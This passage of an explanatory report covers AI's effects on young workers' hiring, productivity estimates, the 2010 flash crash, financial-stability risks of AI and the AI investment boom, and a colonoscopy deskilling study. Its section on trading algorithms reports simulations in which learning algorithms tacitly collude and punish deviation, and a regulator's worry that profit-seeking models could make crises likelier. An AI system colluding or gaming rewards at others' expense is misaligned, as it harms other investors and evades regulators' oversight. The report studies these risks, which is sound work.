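### Other explanations for the gap

Researchers have difficulty isolating ChatGPT's effect on the hiring of young office workers because of other changes around the time of its release. The US central bank had begun to raise interest rates in March 2022, technology firms were recovering from a pandemic hiring boom, many offices had moved to remote work, and the young people looking for jobs had spent part of their education at home. Any of these could have reduced hiring.

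Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of them by comparing otherwise similar occupations. Their estimates below show how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors. If a range includes zero, chance alone could explain the gap.

| What the comparison takes into account | Gap in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
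|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | −1 to 19 |
| All three together | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

#### Interest rates and over-hiring

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed the gap on interest rates soon after the study appeared. Firms borrow less when rates rise, so they may cancel expansion plans and the junior posts that go with them. Iscenko and Millet (2026) suggested testing this directly in their critique of the study. Adjusting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates made almost no difference, partly because the most sensitive ones, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also continued to widen after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects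 industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected offices.

Over-hiring probably explains part of the fall but not most of it. Exposed occupations fared better than others in the first months of the pandemic, and by mid-2020 their young workers had gained about 13 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed occupations. They have since lost about 30 points. By November 2022 they had lost the first 13 and were back to their position of 2018 and 2019. A simple correction should have stopped there, but they fell about 17 points further. Leaving out computer occupations, where over-hiring was most obvious, hardly changes the result.

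#### Remote work

David Deming, an economist at Harvard, favours remote work as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues in person, so they are less attractive to firms whose staff work from home. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The article also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger graduates.

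Lambert and Schindler also found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and falling employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data and still found a link with AI. The two groups used different records and defined junior workers differently, one by role and the other by age, so their disagreement isn't settled. However, remote work cannot easily explain why young bank tellers and receptionists have also fallen behind, because people can't do those jobs from home.

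#### Education

Education is the most serious difficulty. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrinks by half and could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates in general. But AI is also particularly good at the kind of work that people learn through formal education, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because hardly any graduate jobs have low exposure. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a share of graduates above 35%.

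The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 percentage points there, which could be due to chance, compared with 13.2 in the payroll sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. The evidence for a decline is therefore fairly good for this kind of office work but weak for the American economy as a whole.

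### The Danish study

Exposure shows where AI could help, but not which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found this out for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, software development, journalism and teaching. The researchers linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024.

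Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who did not use them, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The economists therefore compared how each group's earnings changed after November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. The changes were nearly the same, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users.

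Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. The share of early-career workers declined by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that the largest effect compatible with their data would account for 0.14 points of that decline.

Chatbots did change people's work. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17% of users at workplaces with an active AI policy had taken on entirely new ones, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but they were too few to raise the average.

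This is strong evidence that firms which adopted chatbots by 2024 did not then replace their junior staff, but it does not rule out every effect of AI on young workers. If all employers in an occupation hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, employment of beginners will fall relative to other occupations, but it will not differ between employers that use chatbots and those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. Their data also end 18 months before the American data, and concern chatbots rather than agents. The two studies would also be consistent if something other than AI had caused the decline in both countries.

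### Graduates and young people in 2026

Recent employment figures for young people are poor but not catastrophic. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) collects several of them. Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and 42% were underemployed, which usually means they had a job that does not require a degree. In the euro area, 15.1% of economically active people aged 15 to 24 were unemployed in early 2026, slightly more than in 2023. The International Labour Organization (ILO) found that youth unemployment had risen since 2023 in eight of the world's eleven subregions.

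Much of this probably has little to do with AI. The OECD and the European Central Bank attribute most of the weakness to a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch between young people's skills and the available jobs. In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* shows that graduates had already been losing ground to other workers for years in September 2023, when only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI.

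Employers' answers suggest that AI has had a modest effect on entry-level work. In a spring 2026 survey described in NACE's *The Impact of AI on the Early Career Labor Market*, just over a quarter said that AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers used to do. NACE, an association of colleges and employers, also found that firms planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026 than from the previous one. Those plans are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of entry-level work, but they could still fit with a decline in particular occupations such as customer service.

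### Displacement, demand and new tasks

To think about how AI could affect employment in the future, many economists use a model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats a job as a set of tasks. AI affects the demand for workers in three ways: it takes over some tasks, it makes the product cheaper so people buy more of it, and it creates new tasks.

A translation agency can illustrate all three effects. It translates 100 manuals a month, and each takes ten hours, six for the draft and four for the corrections, for a total of 1,000 hours. When AI takes over the drafts, only 400 hours remain, which is the displacement effect. The agency can now cut its price per manual from $400 to $250, and customers who used to publish in one language order a second, so it sells 200 manuals. The corrections then take 800 hours. Customers also ask for each manual to be adapted for a voice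 assistant, a new task that takes an hour per manual and brings the total back to 1,000 hours.

The three effects don't necessarily cancel out. With 120 manuals and no new task, the agency would need only 480 hours. Even when total hours recover, the work may go to different people. If trainees wrote the drafts and experienced translators corrected them, the agency now needs more experienced translators and has no work for its trainees. The same pattern appears in the American payroll records, although this example can't show that AI caused it there.

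New jobs also tend to appear later than losses, and often at different firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this delay as computers spread through American offices. Between 1982 and 1998, new employers created an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net total of almost a million a year. By 1998, firms that had first hired employees since 1978 accounted for 42% of all payroll jobs.

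The delay arises because a software company can pass many customer questions to AI as soon as the system is good enough, while someone who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it, find customers and organise sales before hiring anyone. The speed of AI's improvement may matter as much as its eventual size. In a simulation by Esposito and Zhang, a sudden improvement immediately reduced paid working hours by 4.6%. When the same improvement was spread over seven years, hours fell by only about 0.25% and recovered after about seven years.

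These results come from a model. In American data up to early 2026, the researchers found no relationship between exposure to AI and job creation or losses. The model predicts this, but we would also expect it if AI had had no effect on jobs at all.

### Acemoglu's estimate of productivity

The same way of thinking can produce an estimate of how much AI will raise productivity. Acemoglu published a well-known one in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks in the economy that AI would affect by the average saving in cost on those tasks:

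0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu calculated each input by multiplying two estimates. Based on exposure scores, he put the share of tasks that AI could help with at about 20%, weighted by their economic importance. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for only 23% of these within ten years, which gives 4.6%. For the saving, he used early experiments in which AI reduced labour costs by an average of 27%. Since labour is only slightly more than half of the cost of production, the total cost of a task falls by about 14.4%.

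The result is less than 0.07% a year. The forecast is old, and the share of tasks now looks like its most outdated input. The experiments and exposure scores described chatbots from about 2023. Agents can take on longer tasks than those chatbots could. In a later test cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI systems equalled or beat professionals nearly half of the time on economically valuable tasks. If AI affected twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the total gain would be four times as large, or about 2.6%.

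Acemoglu's caution about adoption has held up better. Danish workers say they save time, but their recorded earnings and hours have not changed, and nine in ten executives in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on their firms' productivity. The productivity J-curve suggests gains may still come later. The formula also does not count entirely new products or faster scientific research, so even with better inputs it would not settle how much AI will contribute in the long run.

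### Will new work keep appearing?

Past job creation supports the economists who expect new work to appear. The UN panel noted that roughly 60% of American jobs in 2018 did not exist in 1940. Among professionals the share was 74%, according to research cited by Esposito and Zhang. Nobody in 1940 could have listed these jobs, so the fact that nobody can name future jobs today is weak evidence that they won't appear.

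But people got the new jobs because machines could not do them. When spreadsheets took over an accounting clerk's sums, the clerk could learn to interpret the results, which spreadsheets could not do. If AI eventually learns new tasks as quickly as they appear, new work may not create new jobs for people. The 60% figure also covers almost 80 years, and many people who lost their occupations during that time never moved into a new one.

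The argument that wages will fall is about costs. In the model used by Esposito and Zhang, a firm gives a task to AI when computing and human checking together cost less than paying a person to do it. If a task takes a person one hour at $30, and checking the AI's work takes 12 minutes at the same wage, the checking costs $6. The firm will then use AI if the computing costs less than $24.

Scarce computing can still protect wages. If many firms want the same chips, the price of computing may rise above $24 and make the person the cheaper choice. People can therefore keep their jobs even when AI is better at everything, because firms will use scarce computing where it is worth most. The need for checking also guarantees some human work. But if computing for the task fell to $1 and no one had to check the result, a person could compete only by accepting about $1 an hour. The UN panel's scenario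 of full automation, in which real wages fall sharply, is based on this reasoning.

A lower wage would buy more if AI also made goods cheaper, but rent might not fall, because AI cannot make more land in a city. People may also prefer a human teacher, nurse or musician even when a machine is cheaper. No one knows whether such preferences could support a whole workforce.

Forecasts for the next few years differ almost as widely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American payroll data up to June 2026 show no sign of this in total employment, but his forecast runs until 2030. The argument for falling wages depends on whether AI becomes both cheap and reliable enough to work without people, rather than on Amodei's dates. Studies of chatbots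 in 2024 cannot establish whether it will.

### Who receives the income

Workers' share of income can fall even if they keep their jobs. Before it used AI, the translation agency sold 100 manuals at $400 each and paid for 1,000 hours of work at $30 an hour. Wages were $30,000, or 75% of its $40,000 revenue. With AI, it sells 200 manuals at $250 each and pays for the same hours at the same wage. Wages are still $30,000, but revenue has risen to $50,000, so the workers' share has fallen to 60%. The additional $10,000 goes to the AI supplier, other costs and the agency's owners, while customers gain from the lower price.

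The effect on inequality among workers is less clear. Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* finds that recent AI exposure scores tend to be higher in better-paid jobs. AI could therefore narrow the income gap between lawyers and cleaners while widening the gap between both groups and the owners of AI companies. It could also affect men and women differently, because women in the American payroll records work in more exposed occupations than men at every age.

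The IMF's estimates suggest that poor countries have fewer jobs to lose to AI than rich ones, and less to gain from it. Under Acemoglu's formula, if AI affects half as large a share of tasks in a poorer country and saves the same proportion of the cost, the productivity gain is also half as large, about 0.33% instead of 0.66%. The gain could be smaller still where firms lack reliable electricity or fast internet.

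A poor country can also lose jobs to AI even if its own firms never use it. If a British bank replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the bank keeps the savings in Britain and the Philippines loses the wages. American payroll records and Danish registers would not show those losses.

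## The economy: the 2010 flash crash and AI in finance

Trouble in a financial market can spread in minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices suddenly fell by 5–6% and then recovered almost as quickly. Official reports on AI and finance often discuss this "flash crash" because computers did much of the trading. The country's two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash from trading records and interviews.

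The programs that traded that day were simple algorithms that followed fixed rules, not general-purpose AI, so the crash can't show how a language model would trade. But like the power-grid example, it shows how a system can fail while each part works as designed.

### Thirteen minutes of selling

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of large companies had fallen by about 2.5%. The E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, also had fewer buyers than usual. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

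At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. It used a program set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had used people as well as programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole order took about 20 minutes.

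High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms make money by trading often and avoid holding much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44. The E-mini's price fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis while selling shares or funds that followed the same index, and this spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market.

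By then the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Trading volume was high, but hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. Offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped by another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

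At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Some individual shares fell even further. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check for bad data, and some then withdrew from the market altogether. Orders to sell "at the market price" were matched with whatever offers to buy were left, including offers of a penny that firms had posted only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m.

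### How selling sped up selling

The fund's program sold faster when trading volume was high, on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more contracts. This assumption is often reasonable on a normal day. On 6 May, part of the volume came from traders reselling contracts the program had just sold, so its own sales could make it sell faster.

A simple model shows when this gets out of hand. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in the same minute, counting the original sale. If *V* is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

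10,000 + 0.09 × *k* × *V*

With *k* at 5, the program's sales rise at first but level off at about 1,640 contracts a minute. With *k* at 12, each contract traded in one minute adds 1.08 contracts (0.09 × 12) to the next minute's volume, so the program's sales keep growing.

| Minute | Contracts sold if *k* = 5 | Contracts sold if *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
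| 4 | 1,569 | 4,056 |

The tipping point is a *k* of about 11. The program's owner could not have known in advance whether *k* would be above or below that, because it depends on how other firms' computers respond. A rule to stop selling after a 1% fall in price would have broken the loop in either case.

The numbers above are invented, and the real loop explains only part of the crash. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice that pace, while prices were rising. Fast selling drove prices down only when there were too few buyers.

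### The dispute over the cause

Nobody can rerun 6 May without the fund's order to see what would have happened. On the day the official findings came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in his statement, *Crash Cart*, that there was "no one culprit". Academics and prosecutors have since argued over how to divide the blame.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, the group many people suspected of causing the crash. In a revised draft from 2014, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else.

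In the final version, published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues explain why the 16 accounts could not have absorbed the fund's order. The order was for 75,000 contracts, and the accounts together never held more than about 4,000 on any of the four days. They also traded in much the same way during the collapse as on the calmer days. They normally accounted for about 34% of the selling by traders who accepted a waiting buyer's price, but for 55% just before the best available price fell. Selling at that moment costs slower traders a little money on a calm day, but on 6 May it helped to use up the last buyers, so a crash did not require the fast traders to panic or change their strategy.

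This agrees with the official account, but the two are not independent. The regulators relied partly on an early version of the study, and several of its authors had worked for the CFTC.

In 2015 the American government also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash. Sarao had placed large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, to make other traders think prices were about to fall. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. His main spoofing program accounted for 20–29% of all waiting sell orders. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

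Sarao's guilt is clear, but his admission is weak evidence that he caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied the waiting orders millisecond by millisecond. Sarao's orders were several price steps away from the market price, and they found that imbalances between buy and sell orders that far away had little or no relation to what prices did next. His program had also cancelled its orders by 2:40 p.m., a minute before the steepest fall began. Aldrich and his co-authors thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and found the official explanation consistent with the data.

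Aldrich and colleagues questioned whether the five-second pause in trading ended the crash. A public feed of share prices had been running up to 90 seconds late, and prices started to recover at about the time the feed began to label late trades as late. Perhaps traders had withdrawn because they could not trust their data, and came back when they could. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the feed to catch up.

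In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen blame the crash on a breakdown in trading between markets. Traders who buy in one market and sell in another normally give sellers access to buyers elsewhere. If these traders stop, a large seller has to rely on the few buyers in its own market.

The best-supported explanation of the 2010 flash crash is still that someone placed a large, badly designed order in a market short of buyers. The dispute over the causes matters for AI mainly because investigators could not agree even with a nearly complete record of trades. They also lacked the code for most of the programs involved, and if a language model had been trading, even its code would not have revealed why it sold.

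### What financial authorities expect AI to change

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists four main weaknesses that AI could worsen: reliance on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and models that firms do not understand or control well. It also covers fraud and false information. The IMF, the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, have published similar lists.

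#### Similar trades

Suppose 50 pension funds ask the same language model whether to sell bank shares after a piece of bad news. If they all get the answer yes, they will sell together even though none has copied another. If each fund had relied on a different analyst instead, some would probably have bought.

There is little evidence from real markets. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the IMF looked at exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. It found that funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical fund run by people took more than a year. Frequent trading can turn into a rush to sell, but few funds run with AI exist, and funds that trade often don't necessarily make the same trades.

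Regulators would have trouble seeing the problem build up. When the FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, it received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms which outside AI products they used, but only a few asked about herding or the use of common models.

#### A few suppliers

Banks usually rent general-purpose models instead of building them. The FSB describes a supply chain of specialised chips, cloud computing, training data, models and finished applications. Chip supply is the most concentrated part, and some of the large cloud companies also sell models.

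A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. A bank may not notice that it depends on a single supplier. For example, it could buy fraud detection from one company and customer service from another, and learn only during an outage that both products run on the same model in the same data centres.

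Models that a bank can download and run on its own computers reduce this danger, but they give the bank more to maintain. The FSB also warns that having too many suppliers can make a bank's systems hard to manage.

A supplier's failure matters more if banks use its product for payments or lending than if they use it to summarise meetings. In the British survey, only 2% of AI uses involved fully automated decisions. The FSB also found that the use of generative AI in critical functions appeared limited. In seminar slides, Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, called the growing adoption "not yet transformational". On this evidence, an AI outage would be a nuisance for most banks today. That could change quickly, because a bank can connect a rented model to a payment system much faster than it can replace the model.

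#### Faster withdrawals

Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank can fail if too many customers want their money at once. When Silicon Valley Bank in California got into trouble in March 2023, customers used phones and ordinary banking software to withdraw $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits.

AI agents could remove some of the remaining delay in bank runs. A bank with $10 billion in deposits might hold $2 billion in cash. If worried customers withdraw $200 million a day, the bank has ten days to sell assets or borrow from the central bank. If many of them use agents that move savings at the first sign of trouble, the $2 billion could be gone within hours. Each agent would serve its owner well, since the last customers to leave a failing bank risk losing any money that deposit insurance does not cover.

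This scenario has not been observed so far. A bank or regulator could slow it down, for instance with a waiting period on very large transfers, although customers might then leave even earlier.

#### Fraud and cyberattacks

Criminals already use AI-generated voices and video to defraud companies. In 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. A theft of that size can hurt a company but does not threaten the financial system.

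The Financial Stability Board (FSB) mentions flash crashes and bank runs as possible results of false information. The best-known real case was mild. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and the S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% before recovering within minutes. A false report that a particular bank had run out of money might do more harm, because customers who believed it could make it true by withdrawing their deposits.

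By the summer of 2026, cyberattacks had become the main worry. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies at the end of August. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* quotes him as calling the effect of the most advanced models on cyber risk "the most immediate concern" for the financial system. His concern fits the jump in AI's ability to find software flaws during 2026. An attack on a payment network or cloud company could stop many banks at once, while the damage from an attack on one bank's records might stay at that bank. Bailey asked financial institutions to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from attacks as well as prevent them.

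The FSB is also drafting guidance for firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes 12 proposed practices, beginning with the duty of boards and senior managers to decide whether, how and on what scale to adopt AI. Such guidance is better suited to preventing careless use of AI by a single bank than to reducing the risk that arises when many careful banks choose the same model.

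### Do AI traders follow the herd?

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested herding directly in a 2025 paper for the US Federal Reserve, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave several language models a trading game that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run with finance professionals.

In the basic game, an asset is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. Traders take turns. Each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and may buy, sell or do nothing. The price starts at $50 and adjusts after every trade to reflect the information in that trade.

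Suppose the first trader gets a good hint and buys. The price rises to $70, because there is now a 70% chance that the asset is valuable. If the second trader gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth $50 to her, so she should sell at $70. If she gets a good hint, the chance that the asset is valuable becomes

(0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.84

She should then buy, because she would pay $70 for something worth about $84. Either way, she does best to follow her own hint. The price already reflects what the first trader knew, so she gains nothing by copying him.

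The professionals made the best choice 46–51% of the time. The language models did so 61–97% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the game, and mostly relied on their own hints. Hansen and Lee conclude that advice from AI could reduce the number of bubbles in which people buy because others are buying. But in a version where following earlier traders can be profitable, the models could also herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit.

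The result is encouraging about imitation, but it doesn't rule out similar trades. The game gives traders different private hints, so models that follow their hints will often disagree. In a real market, thousands of investors may give one model the same news and company accounts, and even a model that ignores the crowd could then give them all the same answer.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

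Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a different problem in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which a few traders, two in the basic version, know more than everyone else about an asset's value. Each of these traders is an algorithm that learns by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of how much each order size earns and gradually favouring the most profitable. The algorithms are much simpler than language models and cannot send each other messages.

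In a simple example, an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit the two traders buy raises the price they pay for all units by $1. If both buy four units, the price rises by $8 and each earns 4 × $4, or $16. If both buy only three, the price rises by $6 and each earns 3 × $6, or $18. But each is tempted to cheat, because a trader who buys four while the other buys three earns 4 × $5, or $20, and leaves the other with $15.

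People normally need an agreement to keep such an arrangement going, and these agreements are illegal in many markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which the simulated traders, without any agreement, earned more than competition would allow.

When few random orders disturbed the price, the algorithms learned a form of punishment. Each traded cautiously as long as the price looked normal. After an unusual price move, which suggested that the other had bought too much, both traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable.

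When there were many random orders, the algorithms traded cautiously because of a learning failure that the researchers call "artificial stupidity". If an algorithm tries a large order and loses money through bad luck, it lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and share the higher profits.

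A regulator looking for messages between the firms would find none in either case. Other investors would still lose out, because informed traders who hold back also keep their information out of the price. Real markets have many more traders, and newcomers could profit by undercutting the cautious ones, so the simulation shows only that such collusion is possible.

The two experiments are compatible because Hansen and Lee studied single decisions by language models, while Dou, Goldstein and Ji let simpler algorithms learn from one another's behaviour over a long time. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the related worry that a model that learns from profits might start acting in ways that make a crisis more likely, because crises increase its profits. No one has shown this in a real market.

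### The AI investment boom

The other economic risk in official reports comes from investment in AI, and would exist even if no AI system traded in financial markets. Investors have bought shares in AI companies, and lenders have financed data centres, because they expect large profits. Those profits may be smaller or come later than expected.

In the latest warning, a letter of August 2026, the FSB chair wrote that investors are borrowing more to buy shares and bonds at a time when prices are high, a few companies make up much of the market, and optimism about AI is high (FSB, 2026). Together these could make a future fall in prices worse.

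Borrowing makes a fall in share prices worse because it forces investors to sell. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows another $100 million and buys $200 million of AI shares. Its lender requires the shares to be worth no more than twice the fund's own money. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund holds $180 million of shares and still owes $100 million, so its own money falls to $80 million. It may now hold only $160 million of shares and has to sell $20 million. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further and they have to sell again. Like the program of 6 May 2010, the funds follow a rule that makes them sell whether or not the price is sensible.

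Debt for data centres creates a different danger, that owners will be unable to repay their loans if rents fall. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. For example, an owner might borrow $8 billion at 6% towards a data centre that costs $10 billion. The chips will be out of date in five years, so the lender wants $1.6 billion back each year, plus $480 million in interest in the first year, a total of $2.08 billion. If the owner receives $3 billion in rent and spends $800 million on power and staff, $2.2 billion is left, just enough to pay the lender. If better chips or new competitors push rents down by 20%, only $1.6 billion is left and the owner cannot pay, even though every machine is in use.

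#### Is the spending matched by revenue?

The largest spenders have a good answer to these warnings, because they already sell what they are building. Microsoft reported that sales of Azure, its cloud business, rose 34% to more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, and that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. That year its operations generated about $136 billion in cash, and it spent about $88 billion on data centres and other equipment. Many internet companies of the late 1990s, by contrast, had almost no revenue and depended on selling more shares to survive.

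These figures describe one of the strongest companies, at an earlier stage of the boom, and Azure sells many things besides AI. A smaller firm that borrows to build data centres for one or two AI developers is in a weaker position, because its income depends on whether those developers can pay. Some chip and cloud companies also invest in the developers that buy from them. If a chip maker invests $1 billion in a developer that spends it on chips, the chip maker records $1 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

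The money must ultimately come from people and firms that find AI worth paying for. Their spending has grown fast, which is evidence of demand. But most executives in the four-country survey had seen no effect on their firms' productivity, and firms that still see none in a few years may cancel their subscriptions.

AI could succeed even if many of its investors lose money. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable, and several went bankrupt after 2000 because they had built far more than anyone needed at the time. Much of the cable later carried growing internet traffic, often for owners who had bought it cheaply.

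The harm a similar loss would do to the wider economy depends on who bears it. After 2000 the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell by almost 80%, but the American recession of 2001 was short, partly because shareholders took most of the losses. In 2008 the losses on mortgages reached banks, which then cut lending to firms that had nothing to do with housing. As lenders provide more of the money for data centres, a fall in the value of AI companies becomes more likely to spread as the mortgage losses did.

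## Decisions: doctors who use AI to find growths

On 6 May 2010, computers traded too fast for anyone to approve each order. In medicine, a doctor usually sees the AI's output and makes the final decision, so hospitals and governments often count on that doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. This only works if doctors stay good at the task themselves and check the AI's output.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

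In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced a tool that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the tool was on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors worked on the days without it. They compared roughly three months before the tool arrived with three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while the doctors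 got used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

| Period | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues give it as 6%. In 1,000 examinations, the doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer people.

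Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. However, the doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination, as many as before. These growths are the most likely to become cancer, so the extra growths the doctors missed may have been mostly less dangerous. The sample had too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

### Did the tool cause the fall?

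The doctors also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test his idea.

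The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the estimate almost unchanged. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

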